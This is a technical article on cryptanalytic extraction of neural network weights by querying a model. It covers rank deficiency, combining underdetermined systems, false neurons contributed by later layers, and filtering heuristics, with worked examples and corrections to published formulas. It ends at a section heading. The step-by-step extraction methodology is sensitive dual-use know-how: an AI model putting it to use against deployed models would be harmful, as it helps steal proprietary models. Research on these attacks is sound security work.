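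Even slight random noise gives almost any matrix full rank. *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) therefore counts only the singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest one. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different independent directions, and the number above the threshold is the numerical rank. An attacker can apply the same test to $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$ without any queries, because they already have the earlier layers. Small errors in those recovered weights don't raise the true rank, because the attacker's copy of $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$ contains the same masks, so the same bound applies.

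If the attacker skips this test, the wrong answers also cause errors in the merging step. The partial signature from $(4,0)$ was $(-1,2,\cdot)$, with a ratio of $-2$ between its first two entries, so it doesn't match the answer from $(10,3)$. The attacker would wrongly conclude that the two points belong to different neurons. All of this neuron's critical points in the same region as $(10,3)$ have the same local linear map and produce the same wrong vector. Three of them would match perfectly, and the attacker would accept them as a neuron under the 2020 rule.

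Liu and colleagues found such false components when they ran the original procedure on the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They used 3,000 critical points, and the 16 largest components included some with wrong weights due to rank deficiency.

### How often should this happen?

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the probability of a shortage. They treat the number of active neurons in a layer as a random variable $X$, and write $s$ for the number active in layer $i-1$. The probability that the rank is too low is then, in their paper,

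$$1-P(X\ge s)^{\,i-1}.$$

Each factor $P(X\ge s)$ is the probability that one layer has at least $s$ active neurons. Multiplying the factors assumes that the layers are independent and follow the same distribution. But the exponent is too large by one. Layer $i-1$ has exactly $s$ active neurons by definition, so it can't have fewer than $s$. Only the $i-2$ layers before it can fall short, and the formula should read

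$$1-P(X\ge s)^{\,i-2}.$$

The error is clear when $i=2$. No layer before layer 1 could have too few active neurons, so the probability of failure should be zero if the network has enough inputs and the weights have no special structure. The corrected formula gives zero, but the printed one gives a positive probability.

For a numerical example, take layers of eight neurons, each active with probability $\tfrac12$ independently of the others. If $s=4$, then

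$$P(X\ge4)=\frac{70+56+28+8+1}{256}=\frac{163}{256}\approx0.64.$$

The table gives the predicted share of critical points without a unique solution. The last column averages over all values of $s$ because the number of active neurons in layer $i-1$ also varies from point to point.

| Target layer | Printed formula, $s=4$ | Corrected formula, $s=4$ | Corrected, averaged over $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
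| 2 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 59% | 36% | 40% |
| 4 | 74% | 59% | 56% |
| 8 | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Liu and colleagues write that for a fixed $s$ the failure rate rises quickly with depth. The average failure rate rises more slowly, because points with few active neurons in layer $i-1$ can still have a unique solution. In very wide layers ties are rare, and the attacker succeeds only if layer $i-1$ is the least active of the first $i-1$ layers. If all layers follow the same distribution, the probability of this is about $1/(i-1)$ whatever the typical level of activity, which gives one in three for the fourth layer and one in seven for the eighth.

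But the points with a unique solution are the least informative. In the example with eight neurons per layer, a critical point involves four weights on average, while those with a unique solution average about 3 for the fourth layer and 2.4 for the eighth. The attacker is left with short fragments that overlap too little to merge easily.

### What the measurement adds

The measured failure rate was much higher than any of these predictions. Only about 6 percent of the fourth-layer critical points that Liu and colleagues examined had a unique solution, whereas the corrected calculation predicts 41 percent for $s=4$ and 44 percent on average. The printed formula predicts 26 percent, which is closer only because its extra factor happens to lower the result.

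The gap likely arises because the calculation assumes that layers are independent and have the same distribution. Training doesn't make every neuron active half the time, and the activity of one layer depends on the outputs of the previous one. Even a moderate difference between layers can have a large effect. If neurons in the first two layers are active half the time but those in the third are active three quarters of the time, the same calculation predicts a unique solution at only 9 percent of the fourth layer's critical points. These rates are invented, and the real network may behave differently. Trained weight matrices can also have a lower rank than random ones, and the critical points of one layer are not a random sample of inputs.

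The 6 percent comes from a single narrow network, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in other architectures. But it shows that a unique solution can be the exception as early as the fourth layer, and that the formula can badly underestimate the problem. When the solution is not unique, the attacker must combine equations from points with different activation patterns to recover one neuron's weights.

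### Rank never increases with depth

The bound on $\Gamma$ is one case of a more general result. Feng and colleagues define the rank of a network as the highest rank its matrix of derivatives reaches on the input domain, and they prove that this rank never increases from one layer to the next. Their proof uses the chain rule, which turns a composition of layers into a product of matrices, and the fact that a product's rank can't exceed the rank of any of its factors. The result applies to any layers that are smooth almost everywhere, not just ReLU networks.

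The theorem doesn't prove that the rank must fall, so Feng and colleagues give a separate criterion. The rank drops if a layer's input can move in some directions without changing the layer's output. A ReLU creates such directions whenever some of its inputs are negative, because changing a negative input slightly leaves the output at zero.

They also measured ranks in trained ResNets, MLP-Mixers and Transformers, three families of image classifiers, on the ImageNet dataset. To limit the computation, they varied only a small central patch of each image. The numerical rank fell with depth in all three families. In one ResNet with 2,048 features before its final layer, 131 dimensions were enough to preserve 95 percent of its classification performance.

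Some of this decline occurs even without inactive neurons. Feng and colleagues built a network of 50 linear layers with 1,000 units each and random weights, and its numerical rank still fell roughly exponentially. Multiplying many random square matrices makes the smaller singular values shrink much faster than the largest, until they drop below the threshold. In exact arithmetic, such a product almost surely keeps its full rank. For an attacker, this kind of decline makes the system of equations ill-conditioned, whereas the masks in a ReLU network reduce the exact rank.

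A falling rank doesn't always harm the attack, because the attacker needs only as many independent equations as there are active neurons in layer $i-1$. In the CIFAR-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues studied, the average rank after the 256-neuron fourth hidden layer was 68. A rank of 68 would be exactly enough to recover a neuron in the fifth layer at a point where 68 neurons in the fourth are active, but it would leave the attacker 60 equations short where 128 are active.

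### Why narrowing networks can escape

A layer is contractive if it has fewer neurons than inputs, and expansive if it has more. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most small networks are contractive, while almost all interesting ones have at least one expansive layer. They drew the distinction because it determines how hard it is to find signs, but it also affects the rank of the equations for the weights.

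If each layer is much narrower than the one before, layer $i-1$ usually has fewer active neurons than any earlier layer, and the rank is sufficient. The deepest network in the 2020 experiments, 40-20-10-10-1, had this shape up to its second hidden layer. A shortage could arise only in its third layer, and only at points where the first layer, with 20 neurons, had fewer active than the second, with 10. If every neuron is active half the time, independently of the others, this happens at about 2 percent of points. In a network with eight neurons in every layer, the figure was 40 percent. The first attack's success with three hidden layers therefore revealed little about how it would perform on networks that don't narrow.

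A narrow layer limits the rank of the local linear maps at every later layer, even if the later layers are wide. Suppose a layer of 16 neurons sits between layers of 256. No later local linear map can have a rank above 16, so every point with more than 16 active neurons in layer $i-1$ gives too few equations.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports recovering all four hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 network with about 935,000 parameters and layer sizes 3072-256-256-256-64-10. Liu and colleagues attribute this exception to a strongly contractive fourth layer.

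That explanation doesn't work for rank deficiency, because the rank bound for the fourth layer doesn't depend on that layer's own width. The equations depend on the local linear map of the first three layers, each 256 neurons wide. The narrowing to 64 neurons in the fourth layer would help with a later layer, but this network has none. With independent layers and half the neurons active, only about 35 percent of the fourth layer's critical points would have a unique solution, hardly better than in a network of constant width.

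Other features of the experiment may explain the success. The attacker had only 64 neurons to recover, so it could perhaps lose many critical points and still succeed. The fourth layer was also the last hidden layer, so no later neurons could be mistaken for its own. When the attacker sees only labels, a single point never determines a neuron's weights, even in the first layer, so the method of Carlini and colleagues already combined equations from several points. This may have made up for missing rank, although they didn't present it as a remedy for that problem. They expected the equations to lack a unique solution only in rare cases.

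## How can several underdetermined systems be combined to give one neuron's weights?

At the critical point $(10,3)$ of the small 2-3-2-1 network, the attacker could narrow a neuron's three weights down only to a line, $(-0.8,1.6,0.4)+t\,(-5,3,4)$. A second critical point of the same neuron can pick out the right place on that line. The partial signature from $(4,0)$ was $(-1,2,\cdot)$, so the second weight must be $-2$ times the first:

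$$1.6+3t=-2\,(-0.8-5t).$$

This gives $t=0$ and the row $(-0.8,1.6,0.4)$, which is the true row $(2,-4,-1)$ multiplied by $-0.4$. The attacker now has the third weight, which could not be recovered from either point alone.

But the attacker doesn't know that the two points belong to the same neuron. The point $(7,-1)$ is a critical point of the other neuron in that layer, whose second weight is $-\tfrac43$ times its first. Combining that ratio with the same line gives $t\approx0.145$ and the row $(-1.53,2.04,0.98)$. This row fits both sets of measurements perfectly, but it isn't the weight row of any neuron. A line and a single ratio almost always have a common solution, so the attacker needs at least one more equation to detect a wrong pairing.

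To deal with rank deficiency, Liu and colleagues propose keeping, for each critical point, the whole set of weight vectors that fit the measurements there. They then intersect the sets from different points.

### The set of candidates at one point

If a critical point $x$ leaves the weights underdetermined, the candidates form the affine space

$$S_x=L_x+\ker\big((\Gamma_x^{(i-1)})^{\top}\big).$$

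Here $L_x$ is any solution of the equations, such as the shortest one that a least-squares solver returns. The kernel, the set of vectors $n$ with $(\Gamma_x^{(i-1)})^{\top}n=0$, contains the changes to the weights that no measurement at $x$ can detect. The attacker can compute this kernel from the layers already recovered.

Liu and colleagues write the kernel of $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$ itself, but its vectors have the wrong length. The matrix has one column for each network input, so in their MNIST networks these vectors have 784 entries, while a row of weights in a deeper layer has only 8 or 16. Abad and colleagues use the transpose, as above. They also point out that each inactive neuron in layer $i-1$ adds a coordinate axis to the kernel, because the weight on that neuron could be anything. The kernel therefore accounts for both the gaps in a partial signature and the ambiguity from missing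 rank, and intersecting the spaces can remove both.

The neuron's true row lies, up to scale, in the candidate space $S_x$ of each of its critical points $x$. The scale differs between points because the attacker divides each set of measurements by a different reference value. So the attacker has to intersect $S_x$ with $\lambda S_{x'}$, where $\lambda$ is also unknown.

### A row recovered from two ambiguous points

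Suppose the true row is $(1,2,3,4)$ and all four neurons of the previous layer are active at both points. The first point gives the candidates

$$(2,1,3,4)+\mu\,(1,-1,0,0).$$

Its measurements determine the third and fourth weights, but only the sum of the first two. The second point measures the row at half scale and gives

$$(0.5,1,2.5,1)+\nu\,(0,0,1,-1),$$

so it determines the first two weights and only the sum of the last two.

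The shortest solutions at the two points, $(1.5,1.5,3,4)$ and $(0.5,1,1.75,1.75)$, are both wrong and don't match each other.

Instead, set the first space equal to $\lambda$ times the second. Since $\nu$ can be any number, $\lambda\nu$ can too, and we can simply call it $\nu$ again. The four entries give

$$2+\mu=0.5\lambda,\qquad 1-\mu=\lambda,\qquad 3=2.5\lambda+\nu,\qquad 4=\lambda-\nu.$$

Adding the first two equations gives $3=1.5\lambda$, so $\lambda=2$ and $\mu=-1$. The third equation then gives $\nu=-2$. Substituting $\mu=-1$ into the first space gives $(1,2,3,4)$, the true row.

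The attacker can check these values with the fourth equation, which is still unused. With $\lambda=2$ and $\nu=-2$, its right side is 4, as required. Adding the last two equations gives $7=3.5\lambda$, so they also give a scale factor of $\lambda=2$. For two unrelated neurons, the two values of $\lambda$ would almost certainly differ, and the check would fail.

### How many equations are enough?

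In general, let $e_1,\dots,e_k$ be a basis of the ambiguity at $x$ and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ a basis of the ambiguity at $x'$. The attacker solves

$$L_x+\mu_1e_1+\dots+\mu_ke_k=\lambda L_{x'}+\nu_1f_1+\dots+\nu_mf_m.$$

Only the entries for previous-layer neurons active at both points are useful, because a weight that is free at one point can match anything at the other. If there are $\ell$ such entries, the attacker has $\ell$ equations for $1+k+m$ unknowns. Liu and colleagues accept a match only if

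$$\ell>1+k+m.$$

In the example, the condition is $4>1+1+1$. When neither point is ambiguous, it becomes $\ell>1$, so two ordinary partial signatures must share at least two entries. In the small network, $(10,3)$ and $(4,0)$ share two entries and there is one ambiguity, so the pair fails the condition, which would require $2>2$.

This count works only if $k$ and $m$ leave out the coordinate axes of inactive neurons. For example, if four of eight neurons are inactive at each point, including their axes would make $k$ and $m$ both at least 4, and the condition would require more than nine equations from eight neurons.

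Another way to write the condition shows what the attacker needs from the two points. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the ranks of their local linear maps, and $u$ the number of previous-layer neurons active at one or both of them. With $s$ and $s'$ active neurons, $k=s-r$, $m=s'-r'$ and $\ell=s+s'-u$. Substituting these gives

$$r+r'>u+1.$$

The left side counts the equations from both points, and the right side counts the unknown weights plus the unknown scale factor. The pairs in the table show how demanding this requirement is. The last two rows assume that half of the 256 neurons in layer $i-1$ are active at each point, independently.

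| Pair of critical points | Equations | Unknowns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,3)$ and $(4,0)$ in the small network | 4 | 4 | A solution, but no check |
| The four-weight example | 6 | 5 | A solution and one check |
| Width 256, rank 68 at each point | 136 | about 193 | No unique solution |
| Width 256, after a layer of 16 neurons | at most 32 | about 193 | No unique solution |

The rank of 68 comes from the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues. Two critical points, each with that rank, could still be enough if the same 128 neurons of layer $i-1$ were active at both, because there would then be only 129 unknowns. The best point to pair with a given critical point therefore has nearly the same active neurons in layer $i-1$ but different ones in earlier layers, so that it adds new equations.

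Abad and colleagues avoid solving for $\lambda$ by including every multiple of $L_x$ in the space of candidates. In the four-weight example, each set of candidates becomes a plane through the origin in four-dimensional space. Two unrelated planes of this kind usually meet only at the origin, but these two share a line, which gives the neuron's row up to scale. In general, unrelated spaces can be expected to meet only at the origin if their dimensions add up to no more than the number of weights, and here the sum equals that number. This agrees with the condition of Liu and colleagues, while Abad and colleagues state it only for sums less than the number of weights.

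### How far can the attacker trust a match?

If the coefficients were random and the arithmetic exact, a system with more equations than unknowns would almost never have a solution. In practice the attacker has to tolerate small mismatches, so two unrelated points can match by chance. The risk is highest when there is only one more equation than unknowns, because each additional equation would also have to be satisfied by chance.

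The hard-label attack by Carlini and colleagues also decides whether two points belong to one neuron by checking whether their equations are consistent. They put the rate of false matches from numerical instability on the order of one in a million. A million critical points form about 500 billion pairs, so that rate would produce about 500,000 false matches. They therefore look for groups in which every point matches every other. In their experiment, also testing triples of points and discarding inconsistent ones removed all the false matches.

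Their printed algorithm can match points that belong to different neurons, a problem that the condition of Liu and colleagues avoids. It accepts two points as belonging to the same neuron if the directions measured at both, taken together, have a lower rank than the number of neurons active at either one. In a rank-deficient layer, that can happen simply because both local linear maps have low rank. The attacker therefore has to check that there are enough equations before treating agreement as evidence of a match.

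The coefficients also aren't always random. Both Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues explain that two critical points of a neuron in a later layer can match for structural reasons. A match therefore doesn't prove that the neuron belongs to the target layer.

### What pairwise intersection gains

On the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, intersections let Liu and colleagues use at least 90 percent of the target layer's critical points. Only about 6 percent of fourth-layer points have a unique solution on their own.

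The gain is so large because a point without enough equations of its own can be combined with any other point of the same neuron, and one suitable match is enough. Suppose the same seven neurons of the previous layer are active at two points, and the system at each point has rank 5. Neither system has a unique solution, but together they give ten equations for eight unknowns.

Intersections also removed the false components that rank deficiency had produced in the fourth layer. For instance, any two critical points from the same region as $(10,3)$ share three entries, which is not enough for a match when there are three unknowns.

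Some points can't be used even in pairs. The rank $r'$ can't exceed $u$, so a point of rank 1 can never satisfy $r+r'>u+1$. A point of rank 2 must be paired with a point that has a unique solution and at which every neuron counted in $u$ is active. In the idealised network with eight neurons per layer, each active half the time, about 9 percent of the fourth layer's visible critical points would have rank 1, and about 20 percent of the eighth layer's. Pairing therefore probably helps less in deeper layers, but Liu and colleagues don't break their 90 percent down by layer.

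### Larger groups and the cost of trying them

Combining more than two points lowers the rank needed at each point. Each new point adds equations, but it also adds one unknown scale factor and the weights of any neurons not active at the earlier points. Under the assumptions in the table, three points of rank 68 would give 204 equations for about 226 unknowns, and four would give 272 for about 243. After a layer of 16 neurons, each point supplies at most 16 equations. Recovering a full row of 256 weights therefore takes at least 17 points, plus an 18th to check the result.

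However, the attacker doesn't know which points belong together and has to try combinations. With 3,000 critical points, there are about 4.5 million pairs but 4.5 billion triples. Liu and colleagues considered intersecting three spaces at a time but decided this would slow the attack too much, so all their results use pairs.

Even checking pairs of critical points takes too much computation in wide networks. The time and queries needed to find critical points grow in proportion to the number of points, but the number of pairs grows with its square. Liu and colleagues consider quadratic growth a very loose lower bound on the computation required, given how often the systems are rank deficient. They ran into hardware limits on an MNIST network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons. When they collected 100,000 critical points to attack its fourth layer, only about 12 percent belonged to that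 layer. If those were spread evenly over the layer's 256 neurons, about one in 19,000 of the five billion possible pairs would contain two points from the same neuron in that layer.

Each comparison also takes longer. The arithmetic needed to solve a dense system with standard methods grows roughly with the cube of its size, so a pair at width 256 can take about 33,000 times as much as one at width 8. Carlini and colleagues faced a similar problem in the hard-label setting, where comparing a million points naively would have taken weeks. They left this step out of their reported running time and checked separately that it worked. An attacker therefore benefits from discarding as many later-layer points as possible before computing any intersections.

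### When every point leaves the same ambiguity

Intersection can't remove the ambiguity if all the available critical points share the same undetectable change $n$. If $w$ fits all their equations, so does $w+tn$ for every $t$. The merging condition can still hold in this case. For example, if seven neurons are active and the local linear map of rank 5 is the same at both points, the pair satisfies it because $7>1+2+2$, but the two-dimensional ambiguity remains. The attacker therefore also has to check that the intersection has shrunk to a single direction.

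In the small network, all points where the three first-layer neurons are active share the ambiguity $n=(-5,3,4)$. It makes no difference to the network's output there, because

$$-5h_1+3h_2+4h_3=-31$$

at every such input. Adding $tn$ to the neuron's weights changes its value by the constant $-31t$, and adding $31t$ to its bias cancels the change exactly. If the attacker only wants to copy the function in that region, any $t$ will do. At $(5,0)$, however, the third neuron is inactive and the same sum is $-21$, so the altered neuron's value would be off by $10t$. A shared ambiguity thus causes errors only if the copy has to work for inputs with activation patterns that none of the neuron's known critical points have.

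It may be hard to find points with different patterns in trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found neurons that stayed active or inactive under many queries. For some neurons, the number of queries needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth. If the neurons that limit the rank rarely switch, new critical points may keep adding the same equations. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that sets aside signatures it can't fully recover and tries to identify them later, using critical points from deeper layers.

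## Why are neurons of later layers mistaken for neurons of the layer under attack?

Neurons that rarely switch cause a second problem. A kink found by random search may belong to a later layer, and the original attack relied on such points giving inconsistent results. But when the neurons in between rarely switch, they are often in the same state at several of these points, and the results then agree.

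### The argument for ignoring later layers

Carlini and colleagues first made their argument for the first layer. Two critical points of a later neuron very probably have different activation patterns in the first layer, so the first-layer outputs reach the later neuron through different linear maps. The attacker doesn't know these maps and recovers a different vector each time. Carlini and colleagues expected the same for deeper target layers.

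In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a later neuron is to produce the same vector twice. They attack networks that use the PReLU, a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. The vector recovered from a later neuron depends on the state of every neuron in the target layer and in any layers between the target layer and the later neuron's own. If there are $D$ such neurons, about $2^D$ patterns are possible. They conclude that the chance of recovering the same vector twice is close to zero, so for a target layer with $n$ neurons, they keep the $n$ most frequent vectors.

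However, the number of possible patterns doesn't determine the probability of a repeat, because some patterns can be far more common than others. An attacker also compares thousands of points, so even an unlikely coincidence can occur many times. The MNIST networks in the experiments have only one or two hidden layers, so at most one layer could supply misleading points.

### A false neuron in the small network

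The 2-3-2-1 network shows how the argument fails. Suppose the attacker is still working on the first layer and finds the kink at $(4,0)$, which belongs to the first neuron of the second layer. The signed ratios measured there were $1$ and $-3$, so an attacker who mistook it for a first-layer kink would infer the weights $(1,-3)$. But the true first-layer rows are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0.5,2)$.

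The false row is a mixture of two true ones. At $(4,0)$ only the first two first-layer neurons are active, and the second-layer neuron gives them the weights 2 and $-4$:

$$2\,(1,1)-4\,(1,-1)=(-2,6)=-2\,(1,-3).$$

The same two neurons are active along the whole straight piece of the kink, from $(1,-1)$ to about $(6.57,0.86)$. Any three critical points on this piece all give $(1,-3)$, so under the 2020 rule the attacker accepts $(1,-3)$ as a neuron. The biases also match, because $x_1-3x_2=4$ everywhere on the piece.

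On the last stretch of the kink, the first and third neurons are active instead, and the mixture is $2\,(1,1)-(0.5,2)=(1.5,0)$. As Carlini and colleagues predicted, this doesn't match $(1,-3)$.

A false neuron can also make the original search miss a true one, because the search stops once it has found as many components as the layer has neurons.

### Why the vectors match

Liu and colleagues show that the same thing can happen at any depth. Suppose the target is layer $i$, but $x$ is a critical point of a neuron in layer $i+t$. Let $y$ be that neuron's row of weights, written as a column. Up to a constant, the second difference in direction $\Delta$ is the absolute value of $(\Gamma_x^{(i+t-1)}\Delta)\cdot y$. The local linear map in this expression splits into a part the attacker knows and a part the attacker doesn't:

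$$\Gamma_x^{(i+t-1)}=M_x\,\Gamma_x^{(i-1)},\qquad M_x=I_x^{(i+t-1)}A^{(i+t-1)}\cdots I_x^{(i)}A^{(i)}.$$

A matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if it is transposed, so

$$\big(M_x\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta\big)\cdot y=\big(\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta\big)\cdot\big(M_x^{\top}y\big).$$

The right side has the same form as the attacker's equations for layer $i$, with $M_x^{\top}y$ in place of a true row of weights. This vector has one entry per neuron of layer $i-1$, as a real signature does.

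If two critical points of the same later neuron have the same activation pattern in layers $i$ to $i+t-1$, the matrix $M_x$ is the same at both, so $M_x^{\top}y$ solves both systems up to scale. If the points differ in which neurons of layer $i-1$ are active, they give the attacker different entries of the same vector. The attacker then merges the points as if they belonged to a neuron of the layer under attack, which produces a noise component.

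For the last step, Liu and colleagues write that if the neuron's partial signatures $y_1$ and $y_2$ can merge, then so can the vectors obtained by multiplying each by the transposed matrix. This is true here because the shared pattern leaves the same gaps in $y_1$ and $y_2$, so they are proportional. It isn't true in general, because two vectors that agree only on their shared entries may not agree after the multiplication.

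### How often patterns coincide

For a neuron in the layer just after the target, only the states of the target layer's neurons have to match. The table gives the chance that two points share a pattern, assuming neurons behave independently. The 16-neuron column applies to one layer of 16 or two layers of eight.

| Chance that one neuron has the same state at both points | 8 neurons | 16 neurons | 256 neurons |
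|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.0015% | about $10^{-77}$ |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | about $2\times10^{-12}$ |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 8% |

The first row corresponds to the count by Chen and colleagues, in which all patterns are equally likely. Even then, about five of the 1,225 pairs formed by 50 critical points of one later neuron would share a pattern across eight neurons. A neuron that is active at 95 percent of points has the same state at two random points about 90 percent of the time. If all eight neurons were like this, more than 500 of the pairs would match.

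The derivation applies to every target layer except the last hidden one. The first layer has the most layers after it, yet Foerster and colleagues fully recovered the first two layers of a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. So even where noise components are possible, they may be too few or too small to mislead the attacker. Liu and colleagues attribute the original rule's success in shallow networks to the smaller number of critical points from later layers.

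### Looking for a bend

Liu and colleagues first try to discard individual critical points. The surface of a target-layer neuron bends only at neurons already recovered, so the attacker can compute where each flat piece should end. The surface of a later neuron can bend sooner because it also bends at neurons of layer $i$ and beyond.

For each critical point, the attacker estimates its hyperplane from the measured slopes and computes 100 places where the hyperplane meets the surfaces of recovered neurons. The attacker then queries the target network to check whether these places still lie on the kink. If any doesn't, the surface has bent at an unrecovered neuron on the way, so the critical point belongs to a later layer.

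The small network gives a simple version of this test. First-layer kinks never bend, so an attacker who suspects a first-layer neuron at $(4,0)$ can check any point on the extended line $x_1-3x_2=4$. At $(-2,-2)$ all hidden neurons are inactive and the output is constant, so there is no kink and the neuron can't belong to the first layer. At $(2.5,-0.5)$ the kink is still there, but this doesn't show that the neuron is in the first layer, because the line may bend further on.

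Carlini and colleagues used a version of this test in 2020 to find a suitable critical point for sign recovery. Liu and colleagues apply it to every critical point during signature recovery.

The test often has the most trouble detecting the points most likely to form noise components. If the neurons between the target layer and the later neuron rarely switch, the later neuron's surface rarely bends, and its critical points also tend to share a pattern. Even a missing kink is conclusive only if the calculation is precise enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that the measured direction of a surface contains rounding errors, so a long step along it tends to drift off the surface.

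In the fourth layer of the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, the test removed some noise components but only shrank others. Liu and his co-authors call the test far from sufficient.

### Judging whole components

The attacker next intersects the candidate spaces of the remaining points, which deals with components that are wrong because of rank deficiency. Some noise components remain because their points have a common solution. Liu and colleagues remove them by checking three properties of each component.

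Liu and his co-authors first discard any component with less than a tenth as many points as the largest. A noise component tends to be smaller than a true one because only later-layer points with matching patterns can join it. This filter can also remove a true neuron whose critical points are rare.

They then use the critical points that failed the bending test. Points that merge usually belong to the same neuron, so a component that merges with many known later-layer points probably comes from a later layer itself. The noise ratio measures this:

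$$\tau=\frac{\text{number of merges with known later-layer points}}{\text{number of points in the component}}.$$

Liu and colleagues discard components with $\tau$ above 0.1 in networks of width 8 and above 0.2 in networks of width 16. A component of 40 points with six such merges has $\tau=0.15$, so they would discard it at width 8 but could keep it at width 16.

A noise component also often has many missing entries, because points with the same pattern in later layers tend to vary less in layer $i-1$ as well. Liu and his co-authors therefore discard a component if at least half of its entries are missing and $\tau$ is above zero, even when $\tau$ is below the threshold.

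None of these criteria is conclusive. Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds through experiments on networks whose weights they knew, and an attacker can't check whether those thresholds suit an unfamiliar network. The width of the layer is only a partial guide. If there are more components than neurons, some must be false or duplicated, but if there are fewer, the missing neurons may never switch.

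In the fourth layer of the eight-neuron network, every component left after filtering belonged to the target layer, and the only neuron without a component was always inactive. But Liu and colleagues name the influence of later layers as the main obstacle to recovering much deeper layers in narrow networks, even when the attacker has the correct earlier layers.

### When a later point joins the right component

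A high noise ratio can also lead the attacker to discard a correct component. Suppose neuron $k$ is the only target-layer neuron active at a critical point of a later neuron. The mask $I_x^{(i)}$ then has a single 1, and everything that reaches the later neuron passes through neuron $k$. This makes $M_x^{\top}y$ a multiple of neuron $k$'s row, so the later-layer point merges with the correct component.

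For example, along the middle stretch of the kink in the small network, only the first neuron of the first layer is active, and the kink follows the line $x_1+x_2=0$. At $(0,0)$ the second differences are 2 along both axes, with equal signs, so the attacker recovers $(1,1)$. These are the weights of the active first-layer neuron, although the kink belongs to the second layer.

Liu and colleagues encountered two neurons affected in this way and describe the case as very rare. They first recover the target-layer neurons with low noise ratios, including their signs. If all of these neurons are inactive at a later-layer point, the researchers stop counting that point towards the noise ratio of the component it merged with.

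Comparing biases could also reveal the mistake. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* proposes requiring two partial signatures to agree in bias as well as in weights, to separate similar neurons within one layer. At $(0,0)$ the weights $(1,1)$ imply a bias of 0, but the true first-layer neuron has a bias of 1. The biases always differ in this way, because neuron $k$ is positive at the later-layer point but zero at its own critical points. The comparison doesn't help against ordinary noise components, because their points lie on a common hyperplane in the outputs of layer $i-1$ and their biases therefore agree too.

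### Wide layers produce fewer noise components

The table suggests that noise components should be rare in wide layers unless nearly all neurons stay in the same state.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of width on the fourth layer of a 784-256$^{(16)}$-1 network, using 100,000 critical points. They obtained 189 components with more than two points, and only three didn't belong to the target layer. Those three had 3, 3 and 4 points, while 177 components had at least 5 and 157 had at least 20. A minimum size of five would have removed all the false components, along with nine true ones.

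This is strong evidence that noise components are a minor problem in that layer, although it comes from one layer of one network. It doesn't show that the attack recovered the layer, because the 186 correct components can represent at most 186 of the 256 neurons. At least 70 neurons therefore had no component of this size.

Wide layers don't reduce the number of later-layer points, however, and the attacker still has to compare them with all the others.

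### Filtering points by variance

To reduce the number of comparisons, Liu and colleagues look at how much the entries within a single partial signature vary, which requires no further queries. This suits wide networks because, if half the neurons are active, a partial signature has roughly 128 entries at width 256 but only four at width 8.

The idea is that a vector recovered from a later neuron is built differently from a true row of weights. Each entry adds up the contributions of all active paths from one neuron of layer $i-1$ to the later neuron, and each contribution is the product of the weights along its path. Let $L$ be the number of layers between the target layer and the later neuron's layer, counting the latter. Liu and colleagues assume that every layer has $d$ neurons, that half of them are active, and that all weights are independent with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.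 They derive the variance of an entry as

$$\Big(\frac d2\Big)^{L}\Big[(\sigma^2+\mu^2)^{L+1}-\mu^{2(L+1)}\Big].$$

They take this to mean that the variance rises with $L$, so that unusually high variance indicates a later layer. But if the weights have mean zero, the formula becomes

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{d\sigma^2}{2}\Big)^{L},$$

which grows with $L$ only if $d\sigma^2$ is greater than 2. At width 256, this requires weights with a standard deviation above about 0.088. If the standard deviation is 0.125, the variance doubles with each layer, but if it is 0.0625, the variance halves. In the second case, discarding high-variance signatures would remove target-layer points first. A common way of initialising ReLU networks sets $\sigma^2=2/d$, right at the boundary, and training then changes the weights.

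The formula is only approximate when the mean is nonzero, because it assumes that different paths share no weights. A more serious difficulty is that the scale of each signature is unknown. Dividing by the reference measurement cancels any factor common to all entries, so growth in variance alone can't explain why the filter works.

The measurements support the filter better than the derivation does. In the same wide network, about 11.7 percent of the critical points initially belonged to the fourth layer. As Liu and colleagues tightened the limit on the variance, this share rose to 26.5 percent, then fell to 24.5 percent at the strictest limit. The filter kept a smaller proportion of the points from each later layer than from the fourth. Even at the peak, nearly three quarters of the remaining points came from the wrong layers.

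Liu and colleagues estimate that the filter would make the comparisons up to 5.1 times faster. They calculated this figure because their hardware couldn't handle the full computation needed to measure it. The estimate assumes that the attacker collects extra points to replace the target-layer points lost to the filter, and that the time grows with the square of the number of points. The speed-up is then the square of the factor by which the filter increases the target layer's share. Liu and colleagues expect the real gain to be much larger, because quadratic growth is a lower bound, but no experiment has tested this.

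## How do small numerical errors grow from layer to layer, and what reduces them?

Missing rank and noise components would hinder an attacker even in exact arithmetic, but real attackers must also work with rounded numbers. Carlini and colleagues begin with an attack in exact arithmetic, which returns a perfect copy, and then adapt it to 64-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. The adapted attack returns only an approximate copy, which the attacker must use to calculate the coefficients for the next layer. Liu and colleagues name this imprecision as the main limit on their end-to-end attack, which stopped in the seventh layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer.

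### Where the errors come from

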